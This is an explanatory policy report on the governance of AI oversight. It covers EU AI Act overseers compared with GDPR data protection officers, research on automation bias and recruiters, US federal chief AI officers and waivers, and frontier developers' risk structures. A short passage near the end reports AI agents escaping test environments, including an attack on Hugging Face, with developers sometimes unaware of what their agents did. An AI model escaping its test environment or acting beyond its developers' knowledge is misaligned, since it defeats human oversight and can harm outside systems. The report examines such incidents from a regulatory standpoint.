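EU lawmakers had already created an independent officer role in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Articles 37 to 39 require some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who monitors compliance, advises the organisation and cooperates with the authorities. The requirement applies to public bodies, except courts acting in their judicial capacity. It also applies to organisations whose core activities involve regular and systematic large-scale monitoring of people, or large-scale processing of criminal records or sensitive data such as health records.

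| | Assigned overseer (AI Act) | Data protection officer (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One high-risk AI system in use | The organisation's processing of personal data |
| Instructions from management | Allowed | Forbidden on how to carry out the officer's tasks |
| Reporting line | The deployer decides | Directly to the highest level of management |
| Dismissal | No special protection in Articles 14, 17 or 26 | Forbidden as a response to performing the tasks |
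| Conflicting duties | No specific rule | Other duties allowed only if they create no conflict of interests |
| Power to intervene | Can override or stop the system | Can advise and monitor, but not veto |

An overseer has more power over a running system than a data protection officer, but much less protection if she uses it. A recruiter who stops the ranking program on a busy day may be doing what Article 14 is meant to allow, but her manager can still give her a poor appraisal. A data protection officer can tell the board that a database is unlawful without risking dismissal, at least in law, but has to rely on the board or a regulator to act.

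The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, examined how well these officers' protections work in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The report combines the findings of 25 authorities. The authorities contacted 61,962 recipients and received 17,490 completed questionnaires, a response rate of about 28%. Organisations sent 15,108 of these and officers only 2,382.

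When it announced its report, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), the board called the results encouraging. Most data protection officers said they had the skills and means to do their job and received no instructions on how to do it. Organisations consulted them in most cases and followed their opinions "quite well". But the board concluded that too many officers did not work under these conditions. The problems it listed included inadequate resources, a lack of independence and no reporting line to the highest level of management.

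Conflicts of interest often arose from additional work. Privacy Laws & Business reports in *EDPB* that some organisations gave their officers tasks outside the GDPR that conflicted with their main role. For instance, an officer who also runs the IT department has to judge databases she set up. Several authorities were also concerned about external officers who had too many clients to give each one enough time. The GDPR allows an organisation to hire an officer under a service contract, which suits small firms, but a contractor with a hundred clients can give each only about two working days a year.

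These findings probably make the officers' situation look better than it is. Organisations completed most of the questionnaires, and the board acknowledges that they may have presented themselves more favourably than their officers would have. Answers about compliance were more positive where authorities had opened formal investigations than where they had sent out anonymous mass surveys. Organisations may have answered more cautiously when under investigation, but the authorities also chose different kinds of organisations. The board's European figures are averages of national percentages, so the authority that processed 10 replies counts as much as the one that processed 10,257.

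The review did not measure whether the officers prevented any misuse of data, but its findings are still discouraging for the AI Act. Five years after the GDPR began to apply, many officers lacked the resources or independence that the law guaranteed them, and people assigned to oversee high-risk AI systems will start with weaker guarantees.

### Automation bias

The Act's approach assumes that a system's supervisor will catch at least some of its errors. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, is a well-known reason to doubt this. It can lead people to follow bad advice, as when a recruiter rejects a good applicant because of a low score. It can also lead them to miss a problem the machine has not flagged, as when a program marks a scan as clear and a radiologist overlooks a faint shadow she would have noticed on her own. Researchers studied the bias in aviation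 long before current AI systems existed.

Even a diligent overseer can develop this bias. If a program is right 98 times out of 100, an overseer who checks every case carefully will find nothing wrong in 98 of them and will gradually come to see checking as a waste of time. A heavy caseload speeds this up.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises how the Act deals with it. Providers must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the analysis argues that much of it comes from the design of the system and the setting in which people work. A provider can put a warning on the screen, for example, but only the deployer can reduce the number of applications a recruiter has to process. The analysis also considers the awareness requirement hard to enforce, because an inspector can check that a training course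 mentioned automation bias but would struggle to prove that an overseer was unaware of it at a given moment.

### An experiment with recruiters and lenders

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Their experiment, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), involved 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

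The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received money that tripled in value and decided how much to return to the lender, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained programs to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" programs used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" programs left out gender and nationality. This reduced accuracy in the hiring task from 91.3% to 84.5%, although the researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of applicants.

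Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times, and earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well. The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to see the fair program's grades and 477 to see the generic program's. Those with a program could see how much each characteristic had contributed to the grade. The researchers told the generic group that their program took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

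The warning did not prevent discrimination. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair program, the bias against men disappeared but the bias in favour of Germans remained. With the generic program, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair program than the generic one.

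Gaudeul and colleagues do not attribute this to automation bias. Even when a program rated one applicant much higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. The researchers call this tendency to disregard a program's advice algorithm aversion. They also found that professionals overrode the programs partly to suit their own preferences. A program that people mostly ignored could still make them more biased, because the generic group made more than 5,700 choices, and a slight push in the same direction in each is enough to shift the overall pattern.

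Most of them would also have earned significantly more by always following either program. An overseer can make a fairly good system worse. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The overseer corrects half of the wrong ones but also reverses 10% of the 900 right ones. This removes 50 errors and adds 90, so the total rises from 100 to 140. To reduce the total number of errors, she would have to reverse fewer than about 5.6% of the right recommendations. This calculation counts all errors equally, and an overseer who mainly prevents the most harmful ones could be worth having even if the total goes up.

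The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they received no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The experiment is a limited test of the Act. The professionals were choosing people to add numbers for five minutes, not to fill a job, and a mistake cost them a few euros, with no risk of a lawsuit. Nobody had told them to prevent discrimination, and their pay rewarded them only for choosing good performers, though many employers reward recruiters in a similar way. The three groups differed only in the program they saw, so the experiment cannot show how much better the professionals would have done with training, a different interface or more time.

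### From individual to institutional oversight

Governments had widely adopted human oversight before these results appeared. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe it and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause. For example, a benefits office that wrongly cuts off a family can blame the caseworker who approved the program's recommendation, even if she had two minutes to review the case.

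Green's concerns include overseers' working conditions. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review. A practitioner interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warned that too many people see oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about an AI system once a person reviews its output.

Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and provide empirical evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process. This moves the crucial decision from the caseworker to the organisation, where a safety officer or review council would also have a role. However, a useful program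 might wait months for approval while caseworkers continue to make their own mistakes.

The Commission's researchers reached a similar view in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). They recommend moving from reliance on individuals to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI biases. This system would include guidance on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data that shows decision-makers their own performance and possible biases.

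### Whether the Act's conditions answer the criticism

Defenders of the Act can reply that it requires more than a person's presence. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, and Article 26(2) requires that they have competence, training, authority and support. A caseworker with two minutes per case and no real permission to disagree does not meet these conditions, so her failures are a reason to enforce the Act rather than evidence against it. Green's survey also predates the Act's final text. Oversight also has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the Act, treats accountability and empathy as aspects of fairness alongside non-discrimination. A rejected applicant may reasonably want to speak to a person who can reconsider the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the program.

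The reply is sound on the law's wording, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment makes it less reassuring, because the professionals already had several of the things Article 14 requires. They were experienced, and 55% of them often used decision-support programs at work. They could see how the program had reached its grade, they knew that the generic version might lead them to discriminate, and they were free to ignore it. They lacked guidance, feedback and a reason to put fairness ahead of their pay. Article 26(2) could cover guidance and feedback if regulators interpret training and support broadly, but covering the overseer's incentives would take a very broad interpretation.

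A deployer could test whether its oversight works by planting errors, much as airports insert images of weapons into the X-ray scans that their screeners examine. The supermarket chain could add 50 fictitious applications from excellent candidates to a batch of 2,000, give them low rankings and count how many the recruiter corrects. If she corrects 20, her detection rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The chain could repeat the test after a training course, with a redesigned screen or with half the caseload, and keep whichever change helped most. It should also count how many sound rankings she reverses, since she could correct all 50 by reversing every low ranking. Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly require such a test.

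## US federal agencies: chief AI officers and governance boards

Each US federal agency must name a chief AI officer, and the roughly two dozen larger agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act must also convene an AI governance board. These rules apply to the government's own use of AI, such as a program that helps doctors at a veterans' hospital read scans. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, an organisation can use high-risk AI without putting anyone in charge of AI as a whole.

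The rules for chief AI officers and governance boards come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the president's office that oversees agencies' spending and management. OMB issued the first version, memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in March 2024 under President Biden. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Most of the structure survived, although the titles suggest a sharp turn, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stresses how much the two memos have in common.

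OMB has since added rules on buying language models (summarised in *White House AI Action Plan*, Edwards, 2026). They concern contracts, not officers, and require vendors to meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) still referred to M-25-21 when it revised its AI policy in September 2026.

### The officer and the board

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
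|---|---|---|
| Officer's minimum rank, larger agencies | Senior executive or equivalent | Senior executive or equivalent |
| Officer's minimum rank, other agencies | Grade 15 of the general pay scale | Grade 14 |
| Officer's focus, larger agencies | AI specifically, not data or IT in general | Not specified |
| Board chair | Deputy Secretary or equivalent | Deputy Secretary level or equivalent |
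| Board meetings | At least twice a year | No minimum |
| Uses that need extra safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The officer advises the head of the agency, keeps an inventory of its AI uses, sets up the process for identifying high-impact uses and oversees compliance with the safeguards. The position must be senior enough for regular contact with the Deputy Secretary, who is usually the second-highest official in a department. An official with another job, such as the chief information officer, may also serve as chief AI officer if they have significant expertise in AI.

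The chief AI officer is also vice-chair of the governance board. Other members must represent IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, legal counsel, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. M-24-10 also required someone responsible for equity and suggested a representative of the inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, but M-25-21 leaves both out. The board coordinates and governs the agency's use of AI, but neither memorandum requires it to approve individual uses. A board can therefore meet all its obligations without discussing a program that later causes harm.

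### Promoting AI and controlling its risks

M-24-10 gave chief AI officers 21 responsibilities: ten for coordination, four for promoting innovation and seven for managing risk. These included advocating AI's benefits inside the agency and to the public, and establishing controls to keep the agency from using AI that broke the rules. M-25-21 keeps both the promotion and risk management duties but puts promotion first. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy", while still expecting them to reduce the risks of higher-impact AI.

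The government has given slightly different reasons for combining innovation with risk management. In 2024, some members of the public wanted agencies to wait for other safeguards before removing barriers to AI. *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB's replies to comments, explains that OMB refused because both statute and President Biden's executive order made innovation a core objective, which it had to balance against the risks. By 2025, OMB was arguing that good governance speeds up adoption because clear policies and accountable officials let staff act sooner. In a White House statement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement.

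There is a reasonable case for combining the roles. Project managers have little reason to seek out an official who can only delay them, but they may come early to one who can help with data, money and contracts. An officer with both roles may therefore hear of more projects while they are still easy to change.

The officer's job is difficult when adoption and safety conflict. In the terms of the three lines model, the officer both helps create the risk and checks it. The agency can count new AI uses, but not the harms that a cautious officer prevented. The conflict is worse if the officer is also the chief information officer and bought the system under review. Several commenters wanted such appointments to be temporary, until agencies could set up dedicated AI offices, but OMB declined to require this because agencies differ so much in size, mission and budget. Neither memorandum gives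 the officer special protection from dismissal of the kind the GDPR gives data protection officers.

### What counts as high-impact

The strictest safeguards apply only to high-impact AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect must be on one of six areas:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
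- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

M-25-21 also lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identification of criminal suspects, asylum risk assessments and detection of benefit fraud. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the officer can overrule that judgement at any time.

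Whether a use of AI falls into the stricter category depends largely on the words "a principal basis". Hiring is on the list, but in August 2026 the government's personnel agency said that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). That reading is defensible if a recruiter makes the decision. But the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and lenders found that a program can bias decisions even when it only supports them.

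M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its minimum practices.

### One use from classification to termination

A hypothetical housing agency wants a program that flags benefit claims as possibly fraudulent, so that staff can suspend payments. Fraud detection is on the list of presumed high-impact uses. The project manager argues that the program should be exempt because a caseworker will confirm each suspension. The chief AI officer keeps it in the category because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

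The agency must then follow seven minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, operator training, suitable human oversight, a way for people to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. It could postpone most of these by running a pilot of limited scale and duration, if the chief AI officer certifies it. Participants in a pilot should be able to opt out when possible, though this is difficult to offer when the system detects fraud.

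The agency tests the program on 10,000 old claims, of which 200 were fraudulent. The program flags 150 of the fraudulent claims (75%) and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones (5%), so about 77% of the claims it flags (490 of 640) are honest.

These results go into the impact assessment, along with the program's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. An employee who did not help develop the program then reviews the assessment. She recommends that payments continue until a caseworker has investigated each flag. Her comments must go to the person who accepts the risk and signs the assessment to complete it.

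M-25-21 requires agencies to let officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept risks, and encourages agencies to choose people accountable for the program's results. In this example, that person is the head of the benefits division, who has promised to reduce fraud. He reads the comments, signs, and suspends payments immediately. Like the product director in the ISO/IEC 42001 example, he can overrule a well-informed objection, though his signature at least makes it clear who decided.

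Six months later, appeals take so long that the agency can't claim to offer a timely human review. If it can't fix the problem, it has two main options. The chief AI officer can waive the requirement for timely review if a written assessment of this system finds that complying would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that it is still valid. Otherwise the agency must safely stop using the AI, and its caseworkers go back to checking claims without it.

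M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using AI if they cannot properly reduce its risks, but each agency judges for itself whether it can. This duty is stronger than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, though it mostly enforces procedure. For example, the memo sets no maximum rate of false accusations.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies were supposed to stop non-compliant uses in December 2024, but M-25-21 gave them another year, FedScoop reported. After the new deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a mix of compliance, reclassification and unfinished work, and says some agencies did not respond.

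| Agency | Action reported | Gap or complication |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All practices in place for its one high-impact use | Says it paused or discontinued non-compliant uses, without a number |
| Veterans Affairs | Compliance details completed for 90 deployed uses | Withdrew four uses from deployment, which exempted them |
| NASA | Says its one high-impact use has proper safeguards | Its inventory shows monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review |
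| State | Retired one use that had been in a pilot | No information on appeals for its other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use did not meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact | Did not answer FedScoop's questions |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory | Did not answer FedScoop's questions |

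The agencies' answers do not provide a reliable compliance rate. The General Services Administration said it had not had to terminate any uses, but its inventory does not classify uses by risk. Three other agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had identified no high-impact uses. Reclassifying a use as not high-impact may be correct, since an office assistant such as Copilot is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights, but it is also the easiest way to comply.

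NASA's entry is harder to defend. If the use is in operation, M-25-21 requires a completed independent review, a waiver or a halt. Homeland Security's silence matters more because its tools include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph a person and identify them by biometric matching. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this did not excuse it from a deadline everyone knew was coming.

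Agencies also risk little from OMB if they are late. In 2024, commenters proposed making budget approval depend on compliance, but OMB would not commit to that penalty in advance.

### Waivers and the Homeland Security directive

Commenters on the draft of M-24-10 thought that chief AI officers would have too much discretion over waivers, and some wanted to abolish waivers altogether. OMB kept them but added the annual certification and a public summary of each waiver. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to publish these summaries by 3 April 2026. An agency that keeps a use secret must still publish how many requirements it has waived.

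Very few waivers appeared. FedScoop found that the Energy Department was one of the few agencies using one, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review, although the tool was not classified as high-impact and so apparently did not need a waiver. The low number could mean that agencies follow the practices, or that they find it easier to reclassify a use than to justify an exception in public.

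Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer a much broader power. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the officer waive any of the department's own AI requirements, including its bans on particular uses, such as relying solely on AI output for an arrest, a search or a denial of benefits. The officer must consult relevant officials, document the reasons, and comply with the law, regulations and government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

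In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He objects that the privacy and civil rights offices do not independently review waivers, that Congress and the public are not notified, and that waivers have no expiry date. The officer must still follow government-wide policy, which offers some protection because it includes OMB's conditions for waiving a minimum practice. It protects the department's bans less, since M-25-21 does not list forbidden uses. The department's directive also lets the officer order staff to retire a use that breaks the rules. Because one person can either stop a system or exempt it, the directive's effect on safety will depend heavily on who holds the post.

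### Filled posts and changed decisions

Some agencies, including the Energy Department and Homeland Security, have clearly filled the post of chief AI officer. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler 2025) treats the memoranda as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into structures and procedures officials can carry out. That describes well what they achieved on paper, but an agency can have the structures and still make the same decisions as before.

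The best evidence that decisions changed is that agencies withdrew a handful of AI uses around the deadline, including the four at Veterans Affairs. The timing suggests that the rules had some effect. It doesn't show that an officer or board objected, or that the systems were dangerous, because agencies also drop software that is expensive or disappointing.

OMB's reporting form won't establish whether independent review improves decisions. It has nine questions on risk management for each deployed high-impact use, and agencies answer only one in their own words. An agency can truthfully report that an independent review took place even if it ignored the reviewer's objections. The impact assessments are more informative because each should contain the reviewer's comments and the signature of the person who accepted the risk. An inspector general could compare the two across an agency and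 count how often a serious objection led to a change.

Agencies also face practical obstacles that appointing a chief AI officer does not remove. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors struggle to work out when in a purchase the risk assessments should happen. If an assessment comes after the contract is signed, the agency may have to pay to correct any fault it finds. Staff shortages are another obstacle. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Suitable human oversight is one of the seven minimum practices for high-impact uses, so an agency without the staff to provide it would need a waiver or would have to switch the system off.

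## Frontier developers: the EU code, US state laws and the White House Accord

OMB's memoranda apply to federal agencies that use AI, not to the companies that train it. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Their staff decide whether a new model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. Three kinds of rules now affect how developers organise those decisions: a European code of practice, state laws such as those in California and New York, and an accord that six American companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

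| | EU code of practice (2025) | California's SB 53 (2025) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to proceed | Only if the developer finds the risks acceptable | Developer must publish how it reviews risks first | Not among the four layers |
| Executive who monitors risk | Expected, and separate from research and products | Not required | An internal team checks the controls |
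| Board committee | Expected, or another independent body | Not required | Yes |
| External assessor | Yes, with exceptions | Developer must publish how it uses third parties | Yes, with no common method |
| Staff who report concerns | Protection is one sign of a healthy risk culture | Anonymous channel and legal protection | Not among the four layers |
| Force | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | Law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Voluntary |

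### Deciding whether to proceed under the EU code

The EU AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, the versatile systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. One way to comply is to follow the code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter expands these duties into ten detailed commitments.

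The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they warned that the Act's computing-power threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They wanted the Commission to focus on the most capable ones.

Under Measure 4.2 of the code, a company that signs may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires it to set its criteria in advance, usually as measurable tiers of capability, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail.

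Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 simulated break-ins to company networks. It has decided that a model that succeeds in 20 or more is too dangerous to release with its current safeguards, and has set a safety margin of 5. The model succeeds in 17, which is below the limit but inside the margin, so the developer cannot accept the risk. It could keep the model off the market, restrict it to vetted users or add safeguards, and it would have to reassess the risk before going ahead.

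This is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, under which a manager can sign off on almost any remaining risk. But the developer still chooses the limit of 20, and Measure 4.2 does not specify who inside the company decides whether the risk is within it. The main check on both is a report that the developer must give the Commission's AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report must justify the decision, list the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and explain how the developer reached the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The AI Office can examine the reasoning, but the developer does not have to wait for its approval.

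Measure 4.2 also makes no exception for what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. If one of them wanted to release a dangerous model because a competitor already had, it would have to break the commitment or argue that the risk was acceptable, and that argument would be easier to make if the company's criteria were vague.

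### Four responsibilities inside the company

Commitment 8 requires a developer to define responsibilities for managing these risks at every level of the organisation. Measure 8.1 describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume sufficient.

| Responsibility | Task | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
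| Support and monitoring | Help the risk owners, check their work and conduct risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
| Assurance | Report to the board or another independent body on whether the risk management is adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with internal audit and, where appropriate, outside help |
| Oversight | Oversee the whole process | A board committee or another suitable independent body |

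The arrangement closely follows the three lines model, with a board committee above the lines. Its most useful rule separates the executive who monitors risk from those who run research and products. A head of research who also served as chief risk officer would be judging the models on which their own success depends. But the rule does not stop the monitoring executive from also approving releases.

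None of the four roles includes the power to halt a release. The monitoring executive can advise against one, but Measure 8.1 does not prevent the chief executive from overruling them, nor does it give them the protection against dismissal that data protection officers have under the GDPR. If the monitoring executive is right that the risk is unacceptable, the company breaches Measure 4.2 by going ahead. That gives the monitoring executive a strong argument, but the company's leaders can reply that they weighed the same evidence and found the risk acceptable.

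Under the presumption, a developer may also allocate the responsibilities in other ways that suit its structure, and small and medium-sized companies can give oversight to a single director. In either case, the developer's safety framework must describe the allocation.

Unlike the other instruments, Measure 8.2 requires the company's leaders to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people with these responsibilities. Computing power matters because a safety team may need to run a model thousands of times to find a rare failure, and it competes for chips with the teams that train new models or serve customers. The code sets no minimum for any of these resources.

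Measure 8.3 also requires a company to promote a healthy risk culture. The listed signs include leaders explaining the framework to staff, open challenge of risky decisions, and employees saying in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns. A further sign is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. These are examples, so a company can show a healthy culture in other ways. The lead drafters considered the existing legal protection for whistleblowers too limited and recommended that the AI Office create a dedicated channel where they could report anonymously.

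### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright and safety. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign because it believed the rules would hold back innovation and Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI, Euronews (2025) reported. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either.

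A company that does not sign the code still has to obey the Act. For signatories, the European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Meta, which did not sign, must show by other means that it assesses and reduces systemic risks. Article 55 does not mention a chief risk officer or a board committee, so Meta could comply with a different structure if the AI Office found its risk management adequate.

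Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 101 of the Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists model recalls among the Commission's enforcement actions. A recall is closer to a power to halt than anything the code gives a company's own staff, but it happens after the release.

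The AI Office issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the requests are a preliminary step, and that the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

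In early November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments, including the attack on the software platform Hugging Face. The companies had filed reports, as the Act requires, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that, according to Virkkunen, the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The first of the five conditions for preventing a bad decision, that someone notices the problem, therefore applies to regulators too, because neither the AI Office nor a monitoring executive can respond to an incident that nobody has noticed.

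The code could eventually produce better evidence on whether internal roles work. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show this information to the AI Office on request. An official could then compare a chief risk officer's recommendations with what the company did across many releases. Outside researchers can seldom make this comparison, and the office would need skilled staff to do it. In 2025 the lead drafters supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that ordinary government recruitment would lose the best candidates to other employers.

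### State laws in California and New York

California first tried to make developers name a responsible person in SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to designate senior personnel to ensure that employees and contractors followed the company's safety protocol. An outside firm would have audited these developers every year and assessed whether the senior personnel had real authority. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were, so the veto was not a judgement on the senior personnel rule.

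The state's later law, SB 53, replaced most of these duties with disclosure requirements. It took effect in January 2026, and its strictest rules apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it reviews risk assessments before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff carry this out. The law does not require a safety officer, a review council, a board committee or an outside audit.

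SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it does not. If the framework gives a safety officer a veto over releases, releasing a model over the officer's objection could violate the law. ISO/IEC 42001 can have a similar effect, but under SB 53 a public official enforces the company's promise. The company can still remove the veto if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law may also discourage companies from promising much, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

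The rules on whistleblowers are more specific. A large developer must give employees who work on the most serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers and violations. It must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and pass reports to its officers and directors every quarter, except any the report accuses. This closes a gap in ISO/IEC 42001's guidance on reporting concerns. But the protection is narrow, so an engineer on a product team who notices a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

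New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments that the governor negotiated, follows much of the Californian model. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. A developer could hardly meet that deadline if a council that meets once a month had to approve the report, so the law gives companies a practical reason to put one person in charge of reporting.

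### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Each company will:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems
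- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls
- designate an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company deals with the problems they find

These layers resemble the responsibilities in the EU code but are less detailed. The accord does not require the internal team to be separate from the managers who run research and products. None of its layers sets a limit on acceptable risk or a rule for deciding whether to release a model. A board committee that must ensure the company fixes its problems could reasonably insist on a delay, but the quoted commitments do not specify what happens if the chief executive refuses.

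The accord matters most for Meta, which rejected the European code but has now promised an external assessor and a board committee in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a significant positive step". For a company such as OpenAI, which already had a board safety committee, the accord mainly adds the external assessment.

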